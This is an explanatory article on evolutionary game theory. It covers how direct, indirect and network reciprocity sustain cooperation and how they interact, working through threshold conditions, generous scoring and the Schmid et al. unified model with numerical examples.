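# Direct, Indirect and Network Reciprocity Combined: How the Mechanisms Interact in Sustaining Cooperation

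## What are the three kinds of reciprocity, and what does each need to work alone?

In evolutionary game theory, reciprocity is a family of mechanisms that allow self-interested agents to cooperate even though each act of cooperation is in itself a loss to the helper. Direct reciprocity depends on repeated dealings between the same two agents. An agent helps because its partner can later return or withhold the help. Indirect reciprocity depends on reputation. An agent who helps becomes known as helpful, and third parties then treat it better. Network reciprocity depends on who meets whom. When agents deal with and learn from only a few neighbours, cooperators form clusters, and much of their help goes to one another.

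Theorists have mostly studied these mechanisms separately, and each has a standard condition under which it can sustain cooperation by itself. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak listed these conditions in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), along with one for kin selection and one for competition between groups, which are not forms of reciprocity.

### The games

In the donation game, an agent can pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c. Suppose that both agents choose at the same time, and that b = 3 and c = 1. An agent then earns:

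| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 0 |

A player earns one unit more by defecting, whatever the partner does, because defecting avoids the cost of cooperating and changes nothing else. But if both players defect, they earn nothing instead of the 2 units each they would have earned by cooperating.

The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. *Human cooperation*, a 2013 review of theory and experiments by Rand and Nowak, defines the general game by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S. An agent who defects against a cooperator gets T, and the cooperator gets S. Two cooperators get R each, and two defectors get P each. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting brings 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The gain from defecting therefore depends on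 the partner's choice, which it never does in the donation game. If S exceeds P, the result is the snowdrift game, in which some cooperation survives without any special mechanism.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Four agents hold 10 units each and may put them into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends with 20. If one agent holds back, the doubled pot is 60 and each share is 15, so the free rider, who also kept 10, has 25. Each unit contributed returns only half a unit to its contributor, so an agent always ends with more by holding back, but if everyone does so, each ends with 10.

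Such a dead end is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (one for each player) in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone does worse. When played once, each of the three games above has only one Nash equilibrium, in which everybody defects.

### Why defectors win without help

Evolutionary models don't require agents to work this out. Each agent has a strategy, collects payoffs from its encounters, and passes its strategy on more often the higher its payoffs are. Strategies can spread through offspring or through imitation, in which agents copy others who earn more. Mutation adds variety because agents occasionally take up a random strategy instead of a copied one.

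In a well-mixed population, where any two agents are equally likely to meet, this process destroys cooperation. If i of N agents cooperate in the donation game, Nowak gives the average payoff as b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c for a cooperator and bi/(N − 1) for a defector. With 50 cooperators among 100 agents, b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators average about 0.48 and defectors about 1.52. Defectors also earn more at every other mixture, so the number of cooperators falls. As it does, the population's average payoff drops from 2, when everyone cooperates, to 0, when no one does.

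How fast this happens depends on the intensity of selection, s, which is how much payoffs affect who gets copied. A common formula sets an agent's fitness at 1 − s + sP, where P is its payoff. Under weak selection, s is tiny. At s = 0.01, an agent with a payoff of 3 has a fitness of 1.02 and an agent with a payoff of 2 has 1.01, an advantage of about one per cent. Weak selection treats the game as just one of many influences on success. It also makes the mathematics tractable, and the condition for network reciprocity relies on it.

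### Direct reciprocity: the chance of meeting again

Suppose that after each round of the donation game, two agents play again with probability δ, the continuation probability. On average they play 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Each agent can now base its move on what its partner did before. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

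The textbook condition comes from comparing tit-for-tat with permanent defection. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) each. A permanent defector who meets a tit-for-tat player collects b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defection therefore fails to pay among tit-for-tat players if (b − c)/(1 − δ) is greater than b, and this rearranges to

δ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the continuation probability δ must exceed 1/3. At δ = 1/2, a pair plays two rounds on average, and mutual cooperation earns each player 4 in total, compared with 3 for a defector. At δ = 1/5, the average is 1.25 rounds, and cooperation earns only 2.5, less than the defector's 3.

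This is a condition for maintaining cooperation, and starting it is harder. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses c in the first round with each opponent and gets nothing back, so universal defection remains stable however large δ is. Nowak gives two stricter thresholds. For b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat does better than defection in a population split evenly between them only if δ exceeds 1/2. With the same values and under weak selection, a single tit-for-tat player in a large finite population of defectors has a better-than-random chance of eventually taking over only if δ exceeds 3/5.

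The calculation also leaves out mistakes, and tit-for-tat does poorly when they happen. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. While this lasts, each player averages 1 per round instead of 2.

Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by cooperating after a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is two times in three in the example. In a game of indefinite length, this is the most an agent can forgive before its partner does better by defecting. A partner who cooperates instead of defecting raises its chance of receiving the benefit b in the next round by c/b. That increase is worth c on average, which is exactly what the partner gave up to cooperate. Nowak rates another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, as more robust than either version of tit-for-tat. An agent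 using it repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

### Indirect reciprocity: the chance of being known

Tit-for-tat does not work between strangers who will never meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled this situation in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Every agent has a public score that starts at zero, rises by one when the agent helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each agent's strategy is a threshold, and the agent helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. Agents with a threshold of −5 help everyone, agents with +6 help no one, and those in between discriminate.

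In one simulation by Nowak and Sigmund, 100 agents went through 125 random pairings per generation, and the benefit of receiving help was ten times the cost of giving it. After 166 generations every agent used a threshold of zero, which means helping strangers and anyone whose record is not negative. The same two agents almost never met twice, so direct reciprocity could not have produced this result. Cooperation did not last when the model included mutation. Discriminators, who helped according to the recipient's record, displaced defectors. Agents who helped everybody then spread among the discriminators, defectors returned to exploit them, and the cycle repeated.

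The textbook condition uses q, the probability that an agent knows its partner's reputation. Consider cooperators who help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Among them, a cooperator earns b − c per encounter. A defector gets help only from those who do not know its reputation, and so earns b(1 − q). Cooperation holds if b − c is greater than b(1 − q), that is, if

q > c/b.

For b = 3 and c = 1, agents must know the reputations of more than a third of those they meet. As Nowak points out, the payoff table is identical to the one for direct reciprocity, up to a constant factor, once q replaces δ, so the stricter thresholds of 1/2 and 3/5 also apply. The continuation probability and the spread of reputations each determine how much of the possible gain a defector loses.

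That derivation assumes that observers can recognise a defector, which is difficult under image scoring. Image scoring "cannot distinguish punitive defection against a bad recipient from exploitation" (*Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, 2026), so an agent that refuses to help a free rider loses score just as if it had refused a cooperator, and others may then refuse to help it. A self-interested agent would therefore do better to help defectors and protect its score. The problem becomes serious when agents make mistakes, because even a population of well-meaning agents then contains some with bad scores. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity when agents make errors, whereas a standing strategy, which also uses information about the recipient, is evolutionarily stable.

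The remedy, then, is to judge an act in its context. A strategy for indirect reciprocity has two parts: an action rule, which tells an agent whom to help, and a social norm, which tells observers which actions earn a good or a bad reputation. Image scoring is a first-order norm, since it looks only at the action. A second-order norm also takes the recipient's reputation into account, and a third-order norm adds the previous reputation of the donor. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four simple norms. Under all of them, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation. They differ over bad recipients:

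| Norm | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Simple standing and stern judging both protect the reputation of an agent who punishes. Stern judging also penalises helping the undeserving. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that it emerged under selection and mutation in a model with competition between groups. They attribute this to its lack of ambiguity, since it always punishes bad behaviour but lets a single good deed restore a good reputation.

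These two norms belong to the "leading eight", which Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified by checking which norms sustain nearly full cooperation and resist every rare mutant. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) list the principles the eight share. Good agents help other good agents and stay good by doing so. An agent that refuses to help a good agent becomes bad. A good agent can refuse to help a bad one and stay good, and a bad agent can become good again by helping a good one.

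There are eight norms because these principles leave three judgments open, each of which can be good or bad. The first is how to judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. The other two are how to judge a bad donor who helps a bad recipient and a bad donor who refuses to. The action rule follows from these judgments. A bad donor helps a bad recipient only under norms where helping would restore the donor's good reputation and refusing would not.

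*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* models agents who learn from experience. In a limiting case, all eight norms can persist if the weight that agents place on future payoffs exceeds c/b, a familiar threshold. The classical stability result, however, assumes that reputations are public, so everyone holds the same opinion of everyone else. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) states the same condition. If opinions are private, one observer may consider a refusal to help justified while another, who thinks well of the recipient, considers it unjustified.

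### Network reciprocity: few neighbours

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) models unconditional cooperators and defectors on a network in which everyone has k neighbours. A cooperator loses c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. With i cooperating neighbours, a cooperator therefore earns bi − ck and a defector earns bi.

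Strategies spread by death-birth updating. At each step a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Biologically minded readers can take this literally, but *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* offers a social reading as well: a random agent reconsiders its strategy and copies one of its neighbours, favouring the successful. To measure success, Ohtsuki and colleagues start with one cooperator among N − 1 defectors and ask how likely its strategy is to take over the population. If payoffs made no difference, the probability would be 1/N. Under weak selection and in a large population, it is higher than that if

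b/c > k.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place in the network. Strategies spread locally, so cooperators tend to have cooperating neighbours. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, which adds b to its payoff. It also gives up c for each of its k neighbours, or ck in total, so its payoff is higher than the defector's if b is greater than ck.

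For b = 3 and c = 1, each agent must have fewer than three neighbours, which leaves little more than a ring. Each agent in a ring has two neighbours, so the cooperator's average advantage is 3 − 2 = 1. On a square grid with four neighbours it is 3 − 4 = −1, and selection works against cooperation. Cooperation does better when agents have fewer neighbours. If everyone is everyone's neighbour, the population is well mixed.

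How agents replace one another matters as much as the network does. If an agent who reconsiders may also keep its own strategy, with a chance proportional to its own fitness, the condition rises to b/c > k + 2. Even the ring then needs a ratio above 4, which the example does not meet. Under birth-death updating, an agent first reproduces in proportion to fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Selection never favours cooperators under this rule, because only agents on the border between cooperators and defectors matter, and defectors there always earn more. *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) calls the difference in outcome troubling, because birth-death and death-birth updating differ only in the order of two events and natural populations follow neither order strictly.

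The formula also depends on assumptions that limit its use. In *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, a review of two decades of work on the formula, Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) list the original method's assumptions as weak selection, an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone, and no triangles, meaning that an agent's neighbours are not neighbours of each other. The last assumption fits human societies poorly because friends of friends are often friends. Newer exact methods can handle any network under weak selection but need heavy computation, and the largest population Wang and colleagues found in the literature had about 5,000 agents. Simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues, with 100 and 500 agents, agreed well with the simple rule, including on networks where agents have different numbers of neighbours. They also suggest that b/c > k is necessary but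 not quite sufficient, so the rule is best treated as a good approximation for weak selection.

Unlike the other two kinds, network reciprocity requires neither memory nor conditional behaviour from cooperators. A tit-for-tat player must remember its partner's last move, and a discriminating donor must know the recipient's reputation, but cooperators on a network help every neighbour, including defectors. The pattern of contact protects them through assortment, the tendency of cooperators to meet each other more often than they would by chance.

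With direct or indirect reciprocity, universal defection always remains stable, so cooperators need a critical mass before they can spread. On a network that satisfies b/c > k, cooperators do better than defectors however common they are, under the assumptions above. Ito and Tanimoto (2020) make the same distinction in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*: direct and indirect reciprocity weaken only the temptation to exploit a cooperator, while network reciprocity also reduces the danger of being exploited.

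### What "combined" can mean

Researchers mean different things by combining these mechanisms. In some models, different agents use different mechanisms. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, put direct and indirect reciprocators on the same network and let them compete. Researchers using this approach study which type of agent spreads and how much cooperation results.

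In other models, a single agent forms an opinion of a partner from their dealings with each other and, with a probability λ called receptivity, revises it after seeing the partner deal with somebody else. The agent uses only direct reciprocity when λ = 0 and practises indirect reciprocity when λ = 1. It can also use generalized reciprocity, helping someone because a third party has helped it, although Rand and Nowak class this as a behaviour that needs explaining and not as a mechanism.

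One mechanism can also create the conditions for another. Agents with a few fixed neighbours meet the same partners repeatedly, which raises δ, and may hear more about them, which raises q. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) questions whether clustering supports cooperation in human networks at all, and argues that local interaction matters because it makes direct reciprocity possible. Combining mechanisms does not always favour cooperation, however. In *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) placed tit-for-tat players on a network without changing the continuation probability. The benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation fell under some updating rules but could rise under others.

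## Does adding reputation to personal experience make cooperation easier to sustain?

The textbook conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity look alike but set minimums for different probabilities, so they do not show what an agent gains from using both. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, developed a model in which every agent can use its own experience, its observations of others, or a mixture. The thresholds for both kinds of reciprocity can then be compared because they apply to the same quantity, the continuation probability δ. Most earlier attempts to study the two together simulated competition among a short list of strategies, so the results depended on which strategies were included.

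### One model for both

The model has n agents in a well-mixed population. In each round two random agents play the donation game, choosing at the same time, while all the others watch. After each round there is a fixed chance that another random pair will play. When play stops, each agent's payoff is the average of what it earned in the rounds it played.

Every agent holds an opinion, good or bad, of every other agent. It cooperates with partners it considers good and defects against the rest. Its strategy consists of four probabilities, (y, p, q, λ):

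| Symbol | Probability that the agent... |
|---|---|
| y | considers a partner good before seeing it do anything |
| p | considers a partner good after seeing it cooperate |
| q | considers a partner good after seeing it defect |
| λ | updates its opinion after seeing the partner play with somebody else |

Here q measures forgiveness, whereas in the textbook condition for indirect reciprocity it was the chance of knowing a partner's reputation.

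An agent always updates its opinion of a partner after playing with that partner. If λ = 0, nothing else can change the opinion. If λ = 1, the opinion reflects the partner's most recent action toward anyone. Suppose Ben defects against Ada and then cooperates with Cleo. If Ada uses tit-for-tat, which is (1, 1, 0, 0) in this notation, she still has a bad opinion of Ben and will defect when they next meet. If she uses (1, 1, 0, 1), a simplified form of image scoring, Ben's cooperation with Cleo restores her good opinion of him, and she will cooperate.

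Agents always perceive their own partner's action correctly but misread each action between third parties with probability ε, the observation error. They err independently, so two agents can hold different opinions of a third. Reputations in this model are therefore private, unlike those in the classical results on the leading eight.

The continuation probability δ applies to a single pair of agents, so it can be small even when each agent has many rounds left to play. With 50 agents and δ = 0.2, an agent that has just played can expect about 12 more rounds, but on average only a quarter of a round with the same partner. Tit-for-tat can reward or punish a partner only when the two meet again, while an agent that watches others can respond to how its partner has treated everyone.

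### How far reputation lowers the threshold

Schmid and colleagues looked for cooperative equilibria, which they define as Nash equilibria whose cooperation rate approaches 100 per cent as observation errors become rare. Such an equilibrium exists under direct reciprocity if δ is at least

δ₀ = c/b,

and under indirect reciprocity if δ is at least

δ₁ = c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)).

The first condition is the textbook one again, and for n = 50, b = 3 and c = 1, it requires a continuation probability of 0.33. The second requires only about 0.01 if observers make no errors, and 0.014 if they misread one action in ten.

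The threshold can be this low because an agent's treatment of one partner affects how the next partner treats it, so the relevant chance is that of playing again with anybody. In a population of 50 without errors, the exact threshold is δ = 1/99. At that δ, an agent's chance of playing again with somebody is exactly 1/3, which equals c/b. The condition is thus the same as for direct reciprocity, with the whole population in place of the single partner. In a population of 10, the threshold is 0.053 instead of 0.01, because at the same δ an agent in a smaller population has fewer rounds ahead of it.

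Errors weaken this effect. An observer sees cooperation with probability 1 − ε after a cooperative act and ε after a defection, so cooperating raises an agent's chance of looking cooperative by 1 − 2ε. The two thresholds are equal when (1 − 2ε)b = c, which happens at ε = 1/3 in the example. At higher error rates, reputation is worse than experience alone, and above about 0.34 it cannot sustain cooperation however often agents meet.

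Depending on δ and ε, cooperation may be sustainable through both kinds of reciprocity, only one, or neither. The cases in which only direct reciprocity works depend on the assumption that first-hand experience is free of error. They disappeared when Schmid and colleagues let agents misread their own partners as often as they misread strangers. At an error rate of 0.1, the threshold for direct reciprocity rises from 0.33 to 0.42, while the threshold for indirect reciprocity stays near 0.014. An agent that relies on reputation can tolerate some misreadings by its current partner, because most of its future partners will judge it by what they saw as third parties.

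The assumption that everyone sees every round matters more. Schmid (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, derives the threshold for agents who see only a fraction of the rounds between others. With ε = 0.1 in the running example, δ₁ rises from 0.014 to 0.10 if agents see one such round in ten. If they see one in a hundred, it rises to 0.27, not much below the 0.33 they need without any reputation.

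Hidden defections weaken reputation less than errors about both cooperation and defection do. Suppose that observers always recognise cooperation but mistake some defections for cooperation, perhaps because defectors hide what they did. Schmid's formula then implies that reputation keeps its advantage in the example until observers miss two thirds of all defections. Observers now err only about defections, so the value of a good deed shrinks by ε instead of 2ε.

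An agent with λ = 1 still updates its opinion after its own rounds, so it arguably does not use reputation alone. Schmid tested a version in which agents ignore their own experience entirely. Without errors, the threshold changes from 0.0101 to 0.0103.

### How much to forgive

Exactly one strategy of the form (y, p, q, λ) gives a cooperative equilibrium at λ = 0, and exactly one at λ = 1. In both cases the agent starts with a good opinion of everybody and thinks well of anyone it sees cooperating, so y = p = 1. The two strategies differ in how often they forgive a defection. At λ = 0 the strategy is generous tit-for-tat, with

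q₀ = 1 − c/(δb).

At λ = 1 it is a strategy that Schmid and colleagues named generous scoring, with

q₁ = 1 − [(1 + (n − 2)δ) / (1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε))] · c/(δb).

The thresholds for δ are the values at which these formulas give zero, since a probability of forgiving cannot be negative. In the example, generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of all defections at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.2, its formula gives a negative number and direct reciprocity fails, but generous scoring can still forgive about 55 per cent of defections, even if ε = 0.1.

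The 55 per cent comes from comparing what an agent loses by helping once with what it can expect to gain in the next round. An agent that helps loses 1. It has a chance of about 0.92 of playing again, and its next partner will almost certainly have only watched the current round. Helping instead of refusing raises that partner's chance of helping by about 0.8(1 − q), where 0.8 is 1 − 2ε. Since receiving help is worth 3, the expected gain is 0.92 × 0.8 × 3 × (1 − q), or roughly 2.2(1 − q). This equals the loss of 1 when 1 − q is about 0.45, so q is about 0.55.

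At this value an agent earns the same whether it helps or refuses, which is how generous scoring avoids the problem with image scoring. Refusing to help a defector still damages an agent's own reputation, but others overlook the refusal often enough that the expected damage equals what the agent saves by not helping, so punishing leaves it no worse off. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium without a second-order norm, if agents forgive at random and at the right rate.

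The equilibrium also holds against strategies much more complicated than (y, p, q, λ), including those that use the entire history of play. Schmid and colleagues prove that, as errors become rare, no strategy, however complex, can sustain full cooperation where both generous tit-for-tat and generous scoring fail.

These are strong results, but if every alternative in an equilibrium of this kind earns the same payoff, selection does not remove agents who deviate. Agents who always cooperate can then become common by chance, and defectors can exploit them.

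Generous scoring also requires agents to forgive by a precise amount, q₁. If they forgive more, defectors earn the most. If they forgive less and observers make errors, someone who always cooperates earns more than those who follow the rule. Generous tit-for-tat is an equilibrium with any amount of forgiveness up to q₀, because first-hand experience is accurate in the model. Schmid and colleagues point out that agents need not calculate the right value, since their simulated agents found cooperative strategies by trial and imitation.

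Generous scorers also approach full cooperation only as errors become rare. A formula in Schmid's thesis implies that, with errors in one observation out of ten, those in the example (δ = 0.2) cooperate about 94 per cent of the time. The more elaborate norms known as the leading eight did not clearly improve on this. When Schmid and colleagues tested them in the same framework, with b = 5 and an error rate of 5 per cent, either unconditional cooperators or unconditional defectors could invade each norm as soon as λ was above zero.

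### Why a mixture does not help

An agent might hope to do better by combining the two sources, using a receptivity somewhere between 0 and 1. There is a cooperative equilibrium for every such λ under suitable conditions. Its threshold is

δ_λ = c / (b + λ(n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)).

For 50 agents with b = 3 and c = 1, this gives the following minimum values of δ:

| Receptivity λ | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.35 |
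|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.103 | 0.397 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.027 | impossible |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.014 | impossible |

The lowest threshold in each column is in the top or bottom row. In the formula, λ multiplies a single quantity, whose sign depends on whether (1 − 2ε)b exceeds c. If it does, increasing λ always lowers the threshold, so λ = 1 is best; otherwise, increasing λ always raises it, so λ = 0 is best. Therefore, whenever a mixture of direct and indirect reciprocity can sustain full cooperation, at least one of the two can do so alone.

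The table also shows that even low receptivity lowers the threshold substantially when information is good. With λ = 0.1, an agent ignores nine out of ten of the rounds it observes, but the threshold without errors still drops from 0.33 to 0.08. In a population of 50, a partner plays an average of 48 rounds with others between two meetings with the same agent. Even at λ = 0.1, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of those rounds has replaced the agent's own experience by the time the two meet again.

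The theorem only compares populations in which everyone has the same λ and plays the donation game. Agents apply their λ to every partner, and each new piece of information replaces the last. They therefore cannot keep a separate record of their own interactions, or use reputation for strangers and experience for acquaintances. When errors are rare, these limits don't matter because no strategy can do better. More sophisticated ways of combining the two sources could still do better when errors are common, as the proof does not rule this out. How the sources are combined matters most when experience and reputation disagree.

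### What emerges when agents learn

Universal defection is always an equilibrium in this model too, so the thresholds leave open whether cooperation will ever get started.

Schmid and colleagues simulated learning in populations of 50 agents, usually with b = 5 and c = 1. At each step, a random agent mutates with a small probability μ, the mutation rate. Otherwise, it picks another agent whose strategy it may copy. The chance of copying is one half if both earn the same, and it increases the more the other agent earns relative to the first.

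In the first set of simulations, all agents had to use the same source of information. As expected from the thresholds, reputation produced more cooperation when pairs met only a few times. But when pairs met very often, direct reciprocity produced more, even if observers never made mistakes. The thresholds cannot explain this, because both kinds of reciprocity are easy to sustain under those conditions.

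The explanation lies in how many cooperators it takes to get started. Consider a large population without errors that contains defectors and conditional cooperators, who help anyone they think well of and forgive one defection in ten. With b = 3 and c = 1, formulas in Schmid's thesis give the share of conditional cooperators above which they earn more than defectors:

| δ | Using experience | Using reputation |
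|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 6% | 37% |

If agents use their own experience, a defector can exploit each conditional cooperator once before being found out. That first exploitation matters less the longer the relationship lasts, so the necessary share of conditional cooperators falls towards a low level. If agents use reputation, they know a defector's record before they meet it, so even the first exploitation usually fails. This is a large advantage when relationships are short, but the necessary share doesn't fall as δ rises and can never be lower than c/b.

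Reputation-based cooperators often fail to help each other when they are rare. Most of their partners are defectors, whom they mostly refuse to help. Other conditional cooperators see these refusals and judge them to be bad, because the rule ignores who was refused. When conditional cooperators make up a tenth of the population, they help each other in only 20 per cent of their meetings. This rises to 26 per cent when they are half the population, 57 per cent at nine tenths and 93 per cent at 99 per cent, so most of the benefit comes only when defectors are almost gone. Conditional cooperators who rely on experience always help each other, however few they are, because they ignore how their partners treat defectors.

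Frequent mutation is harmful for the same reason, because it keeps adding agents who follow other strategies. When the mutation rate reached about one new strategy per generation, or 0.02 in a population of 50, cooperation based on reputation declined quickly, while cooperation based on experience hardly changed. *The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity*, an informal account by one of the model's creators, leaves open whether every social norm needs so many followers to have a noticeable effect. A norm that excused justified refusals might need fewer.

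In a second set of simulations, agents could choose between the two sources, and the populations began with defectors only. Schmid and colleagues describe three cases with rare mutation:

| | δ | ε | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rounds, noisy information | 0.3 | 0.1 | Defection prevails |
| More rounds, reliable information | 0.9 | 0.001 | Cooperation, mostly through reputation |
| Many rounds, some noise | 0.999 | 0.01 | Cooperation, mostly through experience |

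The first case shows that cooperation may fail to emerge even when it can be sustained. With b = 5, the threshold for δ is 0.2 for direct reciprocity and 0.007 for indirect reciprocity. At δ = 0.3, both generous tit-for-tat and generous scoring are therefore equilibria, and δ is more than forty times the threshold for generous scoring. The agents nevertheless ended up defecting. Reputation prevailed only in the second case, where a pair that has met can expect ten rounds together. That is much more contact than the theory of indirect reciprocity would suggest, since it assumes strangers who never meet again.

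Even in the second case cooperation was incomplete, and it depended on the strength of selection, meaning how strongly payoffs influenced imitation. The average cooperation rate was 77 per cent at the standard strength, 53 per cent when selection was ten times weaker and 62 per cent when it was ten times stronger. Strong selection made both highly cooperative and highly uncooperative populations more common, but the uncooperative ones increased more. It did not make cooperative populations less stable.

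The quality of information affected learning much as it affected the thresholds. When agents misread their own partners as often as they misread others, they cooperated far less, and experience had an advantage only at very high δ. When they saw just one in a hundred of the rounds between others, reputation lost its advantage in the conditions that had favoured it. More frequent mutation (μ = 0.02) also shrank the range in which agents learned to use reputation, and lowered cooperation within it.

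Schmid and colleagues then let agents combine reputation with personal experience. In populations with a fixed mix, cooperation was never highest at an intermediate mix. When the mix could evolve, agents moved towards reputation or experience under roughly the same conditions as before, but they cooperated less than when they had to choose one source, especially if errors were common. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024), which adds generalized reciprocity to the model, likewise found equilibria that agents do not necessarily learn to use.

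### Beyond the donation game

The argument for generous scoring relies on the gain from defecting always being c, as it is in the donation game. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, asked whether direct and indirect reciprocity can still sustain cooperation in games like this.

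The analysis relies mainly on equalizer strategies. If everyone else uses an equalizer, an agent receives the same payoff however it behaves, so it cannot gain by changing strategy. Generous tit-for-tat and generous scoring are both equalizers in the donation game because they forgive at rates that make the later loss from a defection equal the immediate gain.

One rate of forgiveness cannot match two different gains from defecting. An agent with a good memory can then predict which partners are likely to cooperate, and defect when the gain exceeds the expected punishment. Hübner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When there are more than two agents, observers make errors, and the gain from defecting depends on the partner's choice, a strategy that looks only at a partner's last action and uses third-party information can be an equilibrium only if it acts the same whatever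 it learns. Generous scoring therefore stops being an equilibrium after even a slight change to the payoffs of the donation game.

A strategy can distinguish defection against a cooperator from defection against a defector by considering what both players did in the partner's last round. A memory-1 strategy does this by assigning a separate probability of cooperating to each of the four possible outcomes. This resembles a second-order norm in indirect reciprocity, except that the norm considers the other agent's reputation rather than its action in that round. Win-stay, lose-shift is a memory-1 strategy for direct reciprocity.

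With memory-1 strategies, Hübner and colleagues show that full cooperation can be an equilibrium in every two-player social dilemma, for every value of λ, if δ is high enough and errors are rare enough. For games in which exploiting a cooperator pays more than mutual cooperation, the threshold for their equalizers without errors is

δ_λ = 1 / (1 + (1 + (n − 2)λ)G),

where G is R minus the larger of P and S, divided by the larger of T − R and the difference between P and S. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 give G = 1. Direct reciprocity then needs a continuation probability of 1/2, and indirect reciprocity among 50 agents needs 1/50. The advantage of reputation is thus about as large as in the donation game, and a mixture again falls between the two extremes. Once observers make errors, there are games in which only direct reciprocity allows such equalizers.

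The same formula covers the snowdrift game. In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than exploiting a cooperator, agents need no reciprocity to maintain cooperation because always cooperating is an equilibrium, although they may still get stuck in mutual defection. Memory-1 strategies bring no improvement in the donation game, where equalizers exist under the same conditions with or without the additional information.

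Like generous scoring, these equalizers give agents no positive reason to follow them, and deviators can spread by chance. Hübner and colleagues prove that cooperative equilibria exist. To check the proof, they placed 100 random strategies, one at a time, among agents who used an equalizer with λ = 0.5, and in each of three games all 100 earned the same payoff. The proof does not show how often learning agents would find such strategies, which is harder to determine because no formula for the payoffs is known outside the donation game.

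People also often deal with each other in several matters at once. *A Unified Model of Direct and Indirect Reciprocity in Multichannel Games* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of agents who play two donation games side by side. Agents judge a partner as good if it cooperates in both games, bad if it defects in both, and neutral if it cooperates in only one. An agent can therefore respond to a defection in one game by withholding help in the other.

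Linking the two games lets a profitable relationship support a less profitable one. Suppose that helping costs c = 1 in both games and is worth b₁ = 2 in the first and b₂ = 1.2 in the second. If agents treat the games separately, direct reciprocity needs a continuation probability of 0.5 in the first game and 0.83 in the second. If they link them, the threshold for full cooperation in both is 2c/(b₁ + b₂), or 0.625. With reputation, 50 agents and no errors, linking lowers that threshold from 0.093 to 0.033. Shi and colleagues again found that a receptivity between 0 and 1 does not make full cooperation possible where receptivities of 0 and 1 both fail. In their learning simulations, agents relied on reputation when they had a moderate number of rounds and few errors, and on their own experience when they had many rounds and many errors.

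## What should an agent do when experience and reputation disagree?

Suppose that Bob has always helped Alice, but she has seen him defect against others. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* presents a case like this, in which direct reciprocity suggests that Alice should cooperate with Bob and indirect reciprocity suggests that she should defect. In the model of Schmid and colleagues, Alice never faces this choice because she keeps a single opinion of Bob, based on the last interaction she took into account. An agent that remembers both how Bob treated her and how he treated others needs a rule for when the two records conflict.

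### Four rules and one mistake

Any sensible rule helps a partner when both records are good and refuses when both are bad. That leaves four rules, which differ only in the mixed cases:

| Rule | Good experience, bad reputation | Bad experience, good reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust experience | help | refuse |
| Trust reputation | refuse | help |
| Require both | refuse | refuse |
| Accept either | help | help |

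If each record is wrong one time in ten, independently of the other, an agent that helps only when both are good will wrongly refuse 19 per cent of cooperators and help 1 per cent of defectors. An agent that helps when either is good will wrongly refuse 1 per cent of cooperators and help 19 per cent of defectors. An agent that relies on a single record will make the wrong choice with 10 per cent of each group.

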